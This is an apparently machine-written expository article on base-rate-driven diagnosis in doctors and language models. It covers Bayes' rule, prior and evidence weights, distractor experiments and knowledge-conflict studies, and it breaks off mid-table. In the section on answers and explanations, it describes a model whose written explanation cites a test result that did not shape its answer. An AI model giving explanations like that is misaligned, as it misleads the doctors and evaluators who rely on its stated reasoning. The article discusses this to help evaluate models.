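# Detecting diagnoses and explanations driven by base rates instead of the case evidence

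## When leaning on the typical case is an error

Diagnosis means inferring the most probable cause of the facts in a case. It should take into account both how common each possible cause is and how well it explains the facts. Doctors make such inferences, and so do large language models (AI systems trained on very large collections of text), which now answer medical questions and suggest causes for anything from a fever to a software fault. Both can err by naming the usual cause regardless of the facts. A prior-driven answer is a diagnosis or explanation that would have been much the same if the deciding evidence had been different.

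A hypothetical clinic serves a city where influenza circulates alongside dengue, a viral disease spread by mosquitoes. A woman arrives with three days of fever, headache and aching muscles. Of the clinic's patients with these symptoms, nine in ten have influenza and one in ten has dengue. Her symptoms do not distinguish the two diseases, but a blood test for NS1, a protein the dengue virus releases, can. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 lay participants to sort fictitious patients into common cold, influenza and dengue. They chose these diseases partly because early dengue looks so much like influenza.

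The NS1 result is a discriminating finding, a fact that separates two diagnoses that otherwise look alike. Suppose the woman's test is negative and a model, given her notes, correctly answers "influenza". A model that skipped the test result would have given the same answer, and across a hundred such patients, a model that always answered "influenza" would score about 90%. Accuracy on the typical version of a case is therefore very weak evidence that the finding affected the answer.

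### Bayes' rule with a common and a rarer disease

Bayes' rule fixes how far a finding should move a diagnosis. Its simplest form uses odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of one disease against the other before the finding is known, and the posterior odds are those odds updated for the finding. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the finding in patients with one disease divided by its probability in patients with the other. Clinicians use the same formula but call the odds pre-test and post-test odds. *Bayes at the Bedside* applies it to a blood marker of disease activity in multiple sclerosis. When a test has two outcomes and the comparison is between having a disease and not having it, the ratio for a positive result is the test's sensitivity divided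 by one minus its specificity. *Likelihood ratios* points out that neither sensitivity nor specificity depends on how common the disease is. A doctor can therefore use the same ratio in another clinic and change only the prior odds.

In the example the prior odds of dengue against influenza are 10 to 90, or 1 to 9. Suppose a finding is nine times as probable under dengue as under influenza. Multiplying 1 to 9 by 9 gives odds of 1 to 1, and the two diseases are now equally likely. A finding with a likelihood ratio of 81 gives odds of 9 to 1, which makes dengue 90% likely. (Two separate findings with a ratio of 9 each would have the same effect, provided that within each disease the presence of one does not make the other more or less probable.)

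After the weaker finding, a doctor can defensibly stay with influenza, since the two diagnoses are equally probable. There may still be good reason to treat the patient as a possible dengue case, because missing dengue could do more harm than a needless precaution, but that doesn't make dengue more probable. After the stronger finding, staying with influenza is an error, even if the doctor's words are the same in both cases, because it ignores evidence strong enough to make dengue the more probable diagnosis.

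Base rates should still inform a diagnosis, because ignoring them is an equally serious error. Von Felten and colleagues repeat a standard example. A mammogram detects 80% of breast cancers and correctly clears 90% of women without cancer, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 8. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, a positive result raises the odds of cancer from 1:99 to 8:99, and only about 7% of the women who test positive have the disease. A model is therefore right to lean on the typical case here and answer "probably no cancer" even after a positive test.

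### Two weights for two opposite errors

Because too much reliance on the base rate and too little are both possible, an evaluator needs a measure that tells them apart. The usual one comes from economics and goes back to Grether (1980), in *Bayes rule as a descriptive model*, which reported an experiment on whether people neglect base rates when they revise their beliefs. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition, and a regression can then estimate how much weight each part receives:

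log posterior odds = constant + b1 × log likelihood ratio + b2 × log prior odds

A correct reasoner has a constant of 0 and weights b1 and b2 both equal to 1. If b1 is below 1, the reasoner treats the evidence as weaker than it is; if it is above 1, the reasoner overreacts to the evidence. If b2 is below 1, the reasoner neglects base rates; if it is above 1, the reasoner overuses the prior. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) describes the model as a generalised form of Bayes' rule and cites later work by Chan that derives it from axioms and supports it with an experiment.

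The table applies several pairs of weights to the dengue example, with the constant at 0. Each entry is the probability the reasoner would give to dengue.

| Reasoner | b1 | b2 | Prior 10%, ratio 9 | Prior 10%, ratio 81 | Prior 50%, ratio 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Underuses evidence | 0.5 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Neglects base rates | 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 96% | 90% |
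| Overuses the prior | 1 | 2 | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Underuses both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 75% | 75% |

In two of these rows, the reasoners make different errors but give the same wrong answer. Given the strong finding, the reasoner who halves the weight of the evidence and the one who doubles the weight of the prior both answer 50%, so that case alone can't show which error occurred. A case in which the diseases start out equally common can, because the prior then adds nothing to the sum. The reasoner in the last row, who underuses both the prior and the evidence, is harder for an evaluator to detect, because the two errors cancel on the weaker finding and the answer is exactly correct.

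Describing errors in relative terms can hide underweighting of both the prior and the evidence. *Who is More Bayesian* (Mu, Rawat and colleagues, 2025) compares human subjects with AI decision makers on two-way classification tasks, and uses "conservatism" for excessive weight on the prior relative to the sample and "representativeness" for the opposite. A reasoner with both weights at 0.5 shows neither error, yet still gets most cases wrong. The regression works best on stated probabilities. If a model only names a disease, evaluators can fit a version for yes-or-no choices, but random variation in the answers then shrinks both estimated weights, and their ratio is more trustworthy than either weight.

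Language models can both underuse evidence and neglect base rates, sometimes in the same task. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain asked Meta's open model Llama-3.1-70B what cards its poker opponent was likely to hold. Across 1,084 answers, the model's estimates were closer to the probabilities implied by the cards alone than to those that also accounted for the opponent's play, so it underused the evidence from that play. The difference was small but statistically clear. The model also gave weak "trash" hands a probability of only 17%, which Ilanyan and Jain class as severe base-rate neglect.

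*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) made a broader comparison, between the change in a model's log odds after a piece of evidence and the change that the likelihood ratio called for. The slope of that relation corresponds to b1, and it was below 1 for every model tested. These were pretrained models from 2025 or earlier, and the larger ones followed Bayes' rule more consistently. The test materials may explain part of the shortfall, since the slope varied with how improbable the evidence sentences were as text. The finding is therefore a reason to check whether newer models underuse evidence, but not an estimate of how much they do.

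The opposite fault also occurs in clinical work. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026) describes tests of language models as agents on real emergency chest-pain cases. The failures in clinical reasoning shared a pattern in which one striking test value determined the diagnosis, outweighing the patient's history and the trend of the results. Emergency physicians instead set the prior from the history and update on trends. An evaluator who checked only for over-reliance on the common diagnosis would miss these failures.

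The model with two weights is a simplification. *Two base rates, two weights* (2026) adds another weight for how common the cue is, separate from how common the outcome is. A learner who skips that correction lets a finding count for more just because it is common. Fever is an obvious candidate for this error in the dengue example because nearly every patient has it. That makes it easy to associate with either disease, but it barely helps tell them apart.

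### Three things that studies call "the prior"

The regression needs a number for the prior odds, and studies differ on what that number should describe. The simplest choice is prevalence, the share of a population that has the disease, but this depends on the population. *Likelihood ratios* gives the example of a common form of glaucoma, which affects about 2.5% of South Indians over 40. That figure is a fair starting probability for someone who walks into a general eye clinic, but only until a doctor takes a history or examines the patient. Similarly, the 10% in the dengue case refers to feverish patients at one clinic, not to everyone in the city.

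A second meaning is corpus frequency, which is how often a diagnosis appears in a model's training text. It can be higher or lower than the diagnosis's prevalence. Von Felten and colleagues imagine a screening tool trained on records from a dengue outbreak, which would keep overdiagnosing dengue after the outbreak ended. Medical writing also distorts these frequencies, because journals are more likely to publish an unusual case than an ordinary cold.

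There is evidence that frequencies of this general kind directly affect what language models write. A model produces text by assigning a probability to each possible next word. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) shows that this prediction can be split into two factors: the overall frequency of words, raised to some power, and a part that depends on the context. The power plays the same role as b2. A power of 0 removes the influence of the frequencies, a power above 1 amplifies the differences between them, and the power grows as the context becomes less informative. These are word frequencies, however, and favouring common words is quite different from favouring common diseases.

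It is harder to separate corpus frequency from prevalence in a model's diagnoses. *MoBayes* (2026) describes a system in which a language model handles the language and a separate Bayesian program computes the probabilities. For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 diagnosed cases on its own. The cases covered 49 diseases, grouped by prevalence into common, medium and rare, and GPT-5.4's performance fell sharply on the rare ones. *MoBayes* attributes part of this drop to how often diseases appear in medical text. That may well be right, but a reasoner that knew the true prevalence of every disease and used it perfectly would also do worse on rare diseases, because it would need stronger evidence before naming one.

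In the third meaning, a case resembles a familiar pattern, and the resemblance itself can suggest the answer, without any counting of cases. Psychologists call this the representativeness heuristic. Grether tested whether people use it; in people, it leads to neglect of base rates. Resemblance can favour either disease. Fever and aching muscles in winter are the familiar picture of influenza, and one contrary line in a long set of notes may not change that impression. Pain behind the eyes and a rash are the textbook picture of dengue, and may suggest it even in a patient who has never left Norway.

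Confusing these meanings produces wrong measurements. Suppose a model relies heavily on corpus frequency and does not use the prevalence stated in the case. An evaluator who enters the stated prevalence as the prior will obtain a b2 near 0 and report base-rate neglect, even though the model is relying on a different prior. If the test includes only one pair of diseases, the effect of that prior ends up in the constant, where it looks like a fixed preference for one answer. Part of the remedy is to change the stated base rate, for example by moving the same patient to a clinic where dengue is the more common disease. The answer should shift if the model uses the stated prevalence, but not if it relies on the frequencies in its training text.

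Even in experiments on people, the prior is not easy to observe. In *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating*, subjects formed their own starting beliefs from a grid and then reported them. Because such reports contain error, the analysis used the true prior to correct for it. A model's stated prior deserves at least as much caution.

### The answer and the explanation

A model's written explanation can also be prior-driven, even when its answer is not. Suppose the woman's NS1 test is positive and a model answers "dengue", but would have answered "influenza" if the test had been negative. The test result decided the answer, yet the model may write only that dengue is common in the region and that fever with aching muscles is typical of it, an explanation that would fit any dengue patient. Conversely, a model that always answers "influenza" can mention a negative NS1 test, which makes its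 explanation look careful even though the test did not affect the answer.

The first explanation doesn't tell a doctor the one fact worth checking, and may lead them to distrust a sound diagnosis. The second explanation is more dangerous because it makes the answer seem better supported than it is, when the model would have given the same answer if the test had been positive. An evaluator who grades only the explanations will fail the first model and pass the second.

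Sometimes a model appeals to the prior openly. In one error case from *SUP-MIMIC* (2026), a benchmark of diagnosis from clinical data that includes contradictory evidence, the model wrote that there was no direct imaging evidence and then cited an "extremely high age-related prior probability". That explanation may not reflect how the model reached its diagnosis. In *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) do not treat a written rationale as direct evidence of the process behind an answer. They argue that an evaluator has to alter the clinical evidence or the reasoning and observe how the output changes, if at all, to establish that process.

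"Explanation" can also mean the answer itself, when the task is to explain why something happened. For example, a model asked why a website failed may blame the latest software update because updates often cause failures. This is the same kind of inference as a diagnosis, with causes in place of diseases, and Bayes' rule applies in the same way. However, there is usually no reliable figure for how common each cause is, and the true cause is often not known for certain.

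### The problem of identification

When the prior and the evidence favour the same answer, readers cannot tell from the answer which of them produced it. Statisticians call this an identification problem because the data fit more than one account of the process that generated them. In the regression, if the patients in a test set who have the more common disease also have findings that point to it, the log likelihood ratio and the log prior odds rise and fall together, and the estimates of b1 and b2 become unstable. A collection of typical cases has this problem however large it is.

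Stated probabilities help only a little. *Diagnostic tests performance indices* works through a test whose likelihood ratio is 10.3 for a positive result and 0.3 for a negative one. Applied to the dengue clinic, a negative result would raise the probability of influenza from 90% to about 97%. A model that used the result would differ from one that ignored it by only seven points, and few models report their confidence accurately enough for an evaluator to rely on that difference. A positive result would lower the probability of influenza to about 47%, which makes the atypical case far more informative.

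Even identical probabilities can rest on different amounts of evidence. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. Someone who has seen one head in two tosses and someone who has seen twenty in forty should both put the chance of heads at 50%, but one more head should move the first person to 60% and the second only to about 51%. Li and colleagues then gave language models the same 64 tosses either as a full record or as a summary of the counts, which a correct reasoner would treat as the same evidence. They matched the two conditions so that the model's current estimate was the same in both, then added sixteen new tosses. In five of the six models, which ranged from 8 to 32 billion parameters, the estimates moved apart by factors of 1.6 to 2.5. These are small models and a very artificial task, but the same logic applies to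 a diagnosis, where only new evidence can show how firmly a model holds its answer.

An evaluator can separate the effect of the prior from that of the evidence in three ways. The first is to make them conflict, as with a patient who looks like an influenza case but has a positive dengue NS1 test. The second is to vary one and hold the other fixed, as benchmarks of paired cases do when they change the deciding finding and leave the rest of the notes the same. The third is to remove one, for example by withholding the test result and checking how much of the answer stays the same.

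In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) applied the second method to intensive care records. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, to estimate the risk that a patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. In ordinary use, the patient's condition and the model's earlier estimate change together, so Zeng and Zhang changed them one at a time. Strongly worsening respiratory evidence raised the estimated risk by 45 percentage points on average when the earlier estimate was fixed. Raising the supplied earlier estimate from 10% to 90%, with the evidence unchanged, raised the new estimate by 26 points.

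The experiment shows that each source has an independent influence, which no study of unedited records could have shown. It does not settle whether a 26-point shift is too large. A reasoner who took the supplied figure as its prior and then saw evidence favouring neither outcome would have moved by the full 80 points, while one who knew that the experimenters had chosen the figure without regard to the patient would not have moved at all. The right amount depends on what information the earlier judgement contained that the current evidence does not, and an evaluator has to establish that before calling the shift a bias.

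A b1 close to 0 can also mean that the model lacks the relevant medical knowledge. A model that hasn't learned what a positive NS1 test indicates will answer "influenza" whether the result is positive or negative, and so will a model that has learned this but doesn't use it. Asking the model separately what a positive result indicates can distinguish the two cases.

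## Experiments on doctors: premature closure and misleading findings

Research on this error in doctors goes back decades, mostly under the name of premature closure, which means accepting a diagnosis before properly considering the evidence that is available or obtainable. *Avoiding Cognitive Errors in Clinical Decision Making* (2020) defines it as stopping before obtaining all the relevant information. Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005), in *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*, define it as no longer considering reasonable alternatives after reaching an initial diagnosis, which can happen even when every test result is already in the notes. Their definition is closer to a prior-driven answer, because the early diagnosis acts as a prior for everything the doctor reads afterwards.

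### Reviewers looking back at known errors

Graber and colleagues collected 100 diagnostic errors by specialists in internal medicine from autopsies, quality-assurance work and voluntary reports. Ninety of the cases involved injury, including 33 deaths. The researchers read the records, interviewed the doctors where they could, and listed whatever had contributed to each error. They judged seven cases to be nobody's fault and counted 548 contributing factors in the other 93, about six per case. Faults in the doctor's thinking contributed to 74% of the errors, and faults in the hospital's systems contributed to 65%. Premature closure was the most common cause, while faulty or inadequate knowledge was uncommon.

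The reviewers knew that all of these diagnoses were wrong. A doctor who settles early on the right diagnosis may leave a very similar record, but nobody would have sent it to the study. Without a comparison group of correct diagnoses, the count cannot show that premature closure is more common when doctors are wrong.

Knowing the outcome also affects how many biases reviewers report. Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, asked 37 physicians to read eight case histories and mark on a list which biases were present. The physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases when the outcome implied a correct diagnosis and 3.45 when it implied an error. They also did not agree on which biases were present, with agreement scores for individual biases between 0.000 and 0.044, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

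Training can make reviewers more consistent in identifying premature closure, but it doesn't make that label a better sign of a wrong diagnosis. *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors* (Prakash, Bihari and colleagues, 2017) describes 70 simulated emergencies in which 25 newly qualified doctors were filmed. Two trained assessors scored the recordings with good agreement. They saw premature closure in 78.6% of the sessions, yet the doctors reached the correct diagnosis in 85.1%, so most sessions with premature closure still ended in a correct diagnosis. Prakash and colleagues also report that premature closure tended to occur with anchoring, or fixing on one early feature of a case. Part of that link comes from the questionnaire, because one of its two items for premature closure was whether the doctor had anchored on a salient feature.

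None of this means that premature closure doesn't happen. *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology*, a prospective study that used the physicians' own explanations, again found it among the most common types of error. But it, too, categorized only the wrong diagnoses.

### Planting a misleading finding

Researchers can avoid hindsight in an experiment by deciding in advance what should mislead the doctor, then comparing the same case with and without it. They usually use a salient distracting finding, or distractor, which strongly suggests one disease but is unrelated to the patient's actual problem. *Exploring the role of salient distracting clinical features* (Mamede, Splinter and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a patient with weak muscles caused by an overactive thyroid. The patient also takes pravastatin, a cholesterol drug that can damage muscle, and a doctor who notices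 the drug may stop looking for other causes.

Mamede and colleagues reanalysed diagnoses from 34 residents (qualified doctors in specialist training) and 50 medical students. Five experienced internists listed the distractors in each case and the wrong diagnoses that each could trigger, agreeing on 82% of them before discussion. The researchers then sorted the errors by whether they matched a distractor. When residents worked quickly, 21% of their diagnoses were errors that matched a distractor. When they had to write down the evidence for and against each possibility, this share fell to 12%, and correct diagnoses rose from 43% to 52%. Other outright errors fell only from 18% to 15%, a difference that chance could explain. The same exercise did not help the students. The study could not show that the distractors caused the errors, because the internists identified them after the fact and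 every participant saw them.

In a later experiment, reported in *Why Do Doctors Make Mistakes?*, Mamede, van Gog and colleagues (2014) gave 72 residents 12 cases, with the distractor near the beginning, near the end or absent. On the complex cases, residents were right 43% of the time without a distractor, 18% with an early one and 36% with a late one. Accuracy with a late distractor was not reliably different from accuracy with none.

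Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, used the same design to test how the distractor causes errors. People should spend less time on the rest of the case if the distractor causes premature closure, and more if it makes two diagnoses compete. Al Essa and colleagues timed the reading, whereas earlier studies had inferred premature closure from indirect signs such as incomplete problem lists.

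The researchers recruited 58 fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates who had not yet begun clinical training. Each student diagnosed 12 written cases based on real patients, four in each condition, and saw no case twice. The history, physical examination and laboratory results appeared on separate screens, and the software recorded the time spent on each. One patient was a 45-year-old lawyer with abdominal pain, heavy drinking and a liver that felt irregular. He had cirrhosis, but his history included a distractor, an operation for prostate cancer five years earlier. Two judges gave full marks for "cirrhosis" and half marks for a partly correct answer, and counted "recurrent prostate cancer" as an error matching the distractor.

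| Distractor | Students: accuracy | Students: errors matching the distractor | Students: seconds per word | Residents, complex cases: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| At the beginning | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| At the end | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.36 |

The student columns come from Al Essa and colleagues, and the last column comes from *Why Do Doctors Make Mistakes?*. The distractor reduced the students' accuracy whether it came early or late, and the difference between the two positions was not statistically significant. Reading time fell reliably, by about 11%, only when the distractor came first. The students read the history and the physical examination faster, but the differences in reading time for the laboratory results could have been due to chance.

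The first row shows why the control version matters. Even with no distractor in the text, 13% of diagnoses were ones the distractor would have suggested, so an early distractor added about 20 points, not 33. Accuracy fell by only 16 points. The half marks make the comparison between these figures inexact, but some of the students who followed the distractor would probably have been wrong anyway, with a different diagnosis. Measuring accuracy alone would not have detected this part of the distractor's influence.

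The timing is weaker evidence for premature closure than the title suggests. Al Essa and colleagues acknowledge that confirmation bias could produce the same pattern if students kept reading only to check the diagnosis they already had in mind. They also told students to work as fast as possible and that "the first impression is often correct", which may have encouraged the behaviour they were measuring. Accuracy was low even without a distractor, so many students may have had no sound diagnosis to be distracted from. A late distractor produced almost as many matching errors as an early one, with no reliable drop in reading time, so skimming the rest of the case does not explain those errors.

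The lawyer's cancer history is "unrelated" only because his confirmed diagnosis was cirrhosis. Before anyone knew that, a past cancer was a legitimate reason to consider a recurrence, and the error was letting it outweigh the drinking and the signs of liver disease. A doctor can therefore be right to consider the distractor's diagnosis somewhat more likely.

### The opposite error

A student who diagnoses recurrent cancer has given one finding too much weight and others too little, but this error doesn't show how the student uses base rates. Psychologists have tested the use of base rates separately, and the classic result is that people neglect them. In *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), Kahneman and Tversky gave people short personality sketches and asked how likely each was to describe an engineer rather than a lawyer. Some participants read that the sketches came from a group of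 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others read that the group had 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Under Bayes' rule, the odds on "engineer" should differ more than fivefold between these conditions, but the answers were nearly the same. When a sketch contained no useful information, people in both conditions said about 50%.

Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys (1978) found similar neglect among doctors and medical students at Harvard teaching hospitals. They described a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that is wrongly positive in 5% of healthy people, and asked how likely it was that someone with a positive result had the disease. The correct answer is about 2%. Eleven of the 60 people gave that answer, and the most common reply was 95%.

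Findings that fit a disease without favouring it can push doctors in the same direction. In *Internal Medicine residents use heuristics to estimate disease probability*, Phang, Ravani and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 55 residents, who had already been introduced to Bayesian reasoning, to different versions of four cases. Some versions included extra findings that were typical of the target disease but did not discriminate between it and the alternatives. Such findings have a likelihood ratio of about 1, so they should not change the estimated probability of the disease, but they raised the odds that a resident would diagnose it by a factor of 2.83.

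More recent measurements suggest that practitioners may sometimes use a wrong base rate rather than neglect base rates altogether. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) asked 553 practitioners in the United States to estimate the probability of disease before and after a test. For breast cancer, the median estimate was 5% before a mammogram, when the evidence supported 0.2% to 0.3%, and 50% after a positive one, when the evidence supported 3% to 9%. Moving from 5% to 50% implies a likelihood ratio of 19, more than double the 8 in the mammogram example above. But a practitioner who started at 0.3% and used the same exaggerated ratio would have reached only about 5%. The calculation is rough because it uses group medians, but most of the error seems to come from a starting estimate that was far too high.

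### Faulty habits or missing knowledge

Researchers disagree about why trained doctors make these mistakes. Some blame habits of thought. Corrao and Argano (2022), in *Rethinking clinical decision-making to improve clinical reasoning*, want medical schools to teach students to monitor their own thinking and recognise biases, which they say courses often leave out. Graber's study supports this view, since it found few knowledge failures. Others, including Henk Schmidt, Sílvia Mamede and Geoffrey Norman, think doctors follow a misleading cue mainly when they don't know well enough which findings distinguish similar diseases. Al Essa and colleagues, who include Schmidt and Mamede, therefore treat premature closure as a consequence of misplaced confidence in an early diagnosis, not as a bias in its own right.

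The two views lead to different predictions. If habits cause the errors, haste and distraction should lead to more of them, and a course on recognising biases should reduce them across all diseases. If lack of knowledge causes them, doctors should resist misleading cues only for the diseases they know well, and extra thinking should help only those who know enough.

Training doctors to recognise biases has mostly had disappointing results. Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020), in *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, report that some earlier courses made doctors more aware of bias, but that error rates did not change where they were measured. In a trial by Shimizu, Matsumoto and Tokuda (2013), a checklist of general questions about biased thinking brought no significant benefit, while a checklist of possible diagnoses for the case at hand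 improved accuracy. However, Chua, Seth and Banerjee, in *Debiasing anchoring bias in the context of telemedicine*, report that a combination of debiasing techniques reduced anchoring in a before-and-after experiment on 72 medical students, though less anchoring does not necessarily mean more correct diagnoses. *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* also counts against the prediction about distraction, reporting three experiments in which interruptions had no detectable effect.

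The strongest evidence for the knowledge view is the randomised "immunisation" trial. Mamede and colleagues gave 91 residents in Brazil a two-hour exercise on diseases that cause either chronic diarrhoea or jaundice. For each case, the residents tabulated the findings for and against several diagnoses, picked out those that pointed to only one, and compared their tables with experts' tables. A week later, in what looked like an unrelated study, they read a case of inflammatory bowel disease or viral hepatitis, then diagnosed new cases that resembled the one they had read but had other causes. This procedure aims to induce availability bias, in which a diagnosis comes to mind because the doctor has met it recently.

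On cases that resembled the one just seen, residents who had practised the relevant group of diseases scored 0.40 and the others scored 0.24. Everyone had practised one of the two groups of diseases, so the roles were reversed on the remaining cases, where nothing misled them. The first set of residents had not practised these diseases and scored 0.36, while the others had and scored 0.41, which was not a significant difference. Practice therefore made a clear difference only where the earlier case could push the doctor towards a wrong answer. On unpractised diseases, residents scored 0.36 without a misleading case and 0.24 after one, which suggests that the misleading case itself lowered scores and counts somewhat against explaining the errors by lack of knowledge alone. However, that comparison is between different residents, and the trial did not test it.

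Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues (2020), in *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, measured doctors' knowledge instead of teaching it. After diagnosing eight cases, 62 Dutch residents had up to two seconds per finding to decide whether it belonged to a given disease. Across the four cases where a recently seen diagnosis was tempting but wrong, residents who scored in the upper half on findings that distinguish between the diseases gave that diagnosis 0.35 times on average, against 0.97 times for the lower half. The two halves had been in practice for a similar number of years and spent equally long on the cases. However, knowledge was not randomly assigned, so other abilities that go with it may partly explain the difference.

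Longer training does not replace this specific knowledge. AuntMinnieEurope's *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors* describes an earlier experiment by Mamede's group, in which first-year residents scored an average of 2.03 and second-year residents 1.55 before they reflected on the cases. Reflection raised the scores to 2.31 and 2.03, respectively. Welsh, Copp and Breyer likewise found that anchoring on a previous assessment did not vary significantly with training among 124 people, from medical students to practising physicians. Participants relied more on the assessment when it came from someone with greater expertise, which may be reasonable.

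On balance, the knowledge view has better experimental support, but much of that support comes from overlapping teams using written cases, and experiments do not always produce the bias. Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021) tried the availability procedure on 117 residents and could not replicate the effect (*The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*). They suspect that their cases had so many possible causes that the residents thought harder about them.

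### What an evaluator can borrow

The distractor design can be used on language models with almost no changes. An evaluator writes a case with a known diagnosis, adds a distractor finding that suggests a different one, and lists in advance the wrong answers that would count as following the distractor. Running the case without the distractor shows how often the model gives those answers anyway. Moving the distractor from the beginning of the case to the end shows whether order affects the answer, which it shouldn't if the facts are the same.

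Al Essa and colleagues could not show a student the same case three times, because the student would have remembered it, so they compared averages across different people. But a model that starts each session with no memory of the last can diagnose every version of every case several times, which lets the evaluator see which individual diagnoses the distractor changed.

The dispute over knowledge is another reason to ask the model separately which findings distinguish the two diseases, much as the Dutch experiment did with its rapid recognition task. If the model can't identify them, prompting it to reason more carefully would probably help as little as reflection helped the students in Rotterdam.

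Reading time can't show premature closure in a standard language model, because the model performs about the same amount of computation on each word of the notes, however suggestive the earlier words were. The length of its written reasoning could be measured instead, but time is an ambiguous signal even in people. The Dutch residents spent slightly longer on the cases that might mislead them (79 seconds against 76), whereas the students in the Emirates read faster. Researchers can look for premature closure more directly by revealing a case in stages and recording when the model commits to a diagnosis. Language models also have no real counterpart to fatigue or the pressure of a crowded emergency room. Researchers can tell a model to hurry, but any change in its answers would be an effect of the instruction, not of tiredness or lack of time.

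A distractor test also doesn't measure whether a model uses the deciding findings. It changes the misleading finding and keeps the deciding ones fixed, so a model can pass by ignoring the distractor and naming the usual disease for that kind of patient. If the lawyer's notes already suggest cirrhosis because he drinks heavily, a model can correctly answer "cirrhosis" without using any of the findings about his liver.

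## Texts that contradict what a model has learned

A knowledge conflict exists when the text given to a model contradicts something the model learned in training. Unlike distractor tests, knowledge-conflict experiments directly test how far a model relies on that training, usually with trivia questions. A model has greater context faithfulness the more closely its answers follow the text.

In the basic design, an evaluator asks a model a question, such as who directed a certain film, without supplying any text, and records the answer. The evaluator then supplies a passage that names someone else and asks again. Repeating this over many questions shows how often the model keeps its earlier answer and how often it gives the one in the passage.

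*Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) added two checks. A separate program confirmed that each passage supported the new answer. The researchers also had each model write out the background to its original answer, then gave it that background as the passage. If the answer changed, they discarded the question, because the model had no firm answer for a text to contradict. On PopQA, a large set of trivia questions, this removed between 2% and 17% of questions, depending on the model.

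### The memorisation ratio

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, scored models with what is now the usual measure:

memorisation ratio = original answers ÷ (original answers + substituted answers)

The original answer is the one the model learned, and the substituted answer is the one in the altered passage. If a model gives the original answer to 20 questions out of 100, the substituted answer to 60 and something else to the other 20, its ratio is 20 ÷ (20 + 60), or 25%. A model that gives 10 original answers and 30 substituted ones also has a ratio of 25%, although it gives neither answer to the other 60 questions.

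*Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that a low ratio can also mean that the model never knew the answer, rather than that it knew the answer and gave it up. Longpre and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly when given the unaltered passage, but it may not have been able to answer them without a passage.

### Why early models kept to memory

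Longpre and colleagues further trained versions of T5, a Google language model, to answer questions from a retrieved passage. They then replaced the answer in the passage with another name of the same type. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, but the model still answered "Germany". A model trained on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, gave the original answer up to 20% of the time. A model trained on questions about news articles did so up to 75% of the time.

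Much of this came from the models' training. The ratio was 29.5% on questions the first model had trained on, but 1.5% on new questions whose answers never appeared in the training set. It was also higher when the training passages were less relevant, as expected if the model had learned that the passage often doesn't contain the answer. Adding altered passages to the training data cut the ratio on the training questions from 29.5% to 2.6%. Similarly, *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports ratios below 3.6% and 8.5% on two question sets for a model trained with several passages per question. The ratio rose with model size, from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion on familiar questions.

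Xie and colleagues tested general chat models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, and compared two ways of writing the contrary text. Swapping names, as Longpre and colleagues had done, produced sentences such as one in which London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument. When given only such a text, the models often kept to memory, especially the larger ones. When ChatGPT instead wrote a fluent passage supporting the false answer, the models mostly followed it. With two fluent contrary passages and none supporting the remembered answer, the memorisation ratio on PopQA was 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4.

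The ratio rose again when the models also had a passage supporting their original answer. It was 43.0% for ChatGPT and 65.4% for GPT-4 with one passage on each side, and 30.0% and 50.3% with two contrary passages and one supporting passage. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias. But two equally strong opposing passages cancel out, so a reasoner should keep its earlier answer. The two-against-one result is better evidence of bias. GPT-4 had answered 48.7% of the PopQA questions wrongly without a text, so it had little reason to be so confident in its original answers.

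### Three situations, and how well they explain the results

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that earlier studies disagreed because they had tested different situations. When a model sees a single document, whether it follows the document depends on the document's quality. When another document or the model's own earlier answer has also brought up what the model knows, the outcome depends on how well the model knows the fact. When the task specifies which source to use, that instruction determines which source the model follows.

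Jeripity Venkata tested five models on 450 PopQA questions, each paired with a sentence that gave a false answer. The table shows how often each model followed the false sentence. The last two columns come from a subset of 100 questions.

| Model | Sentence alone | After the model's own answer | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 100% | 7.6% |
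| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 100% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 100% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 100% | 50.6% |
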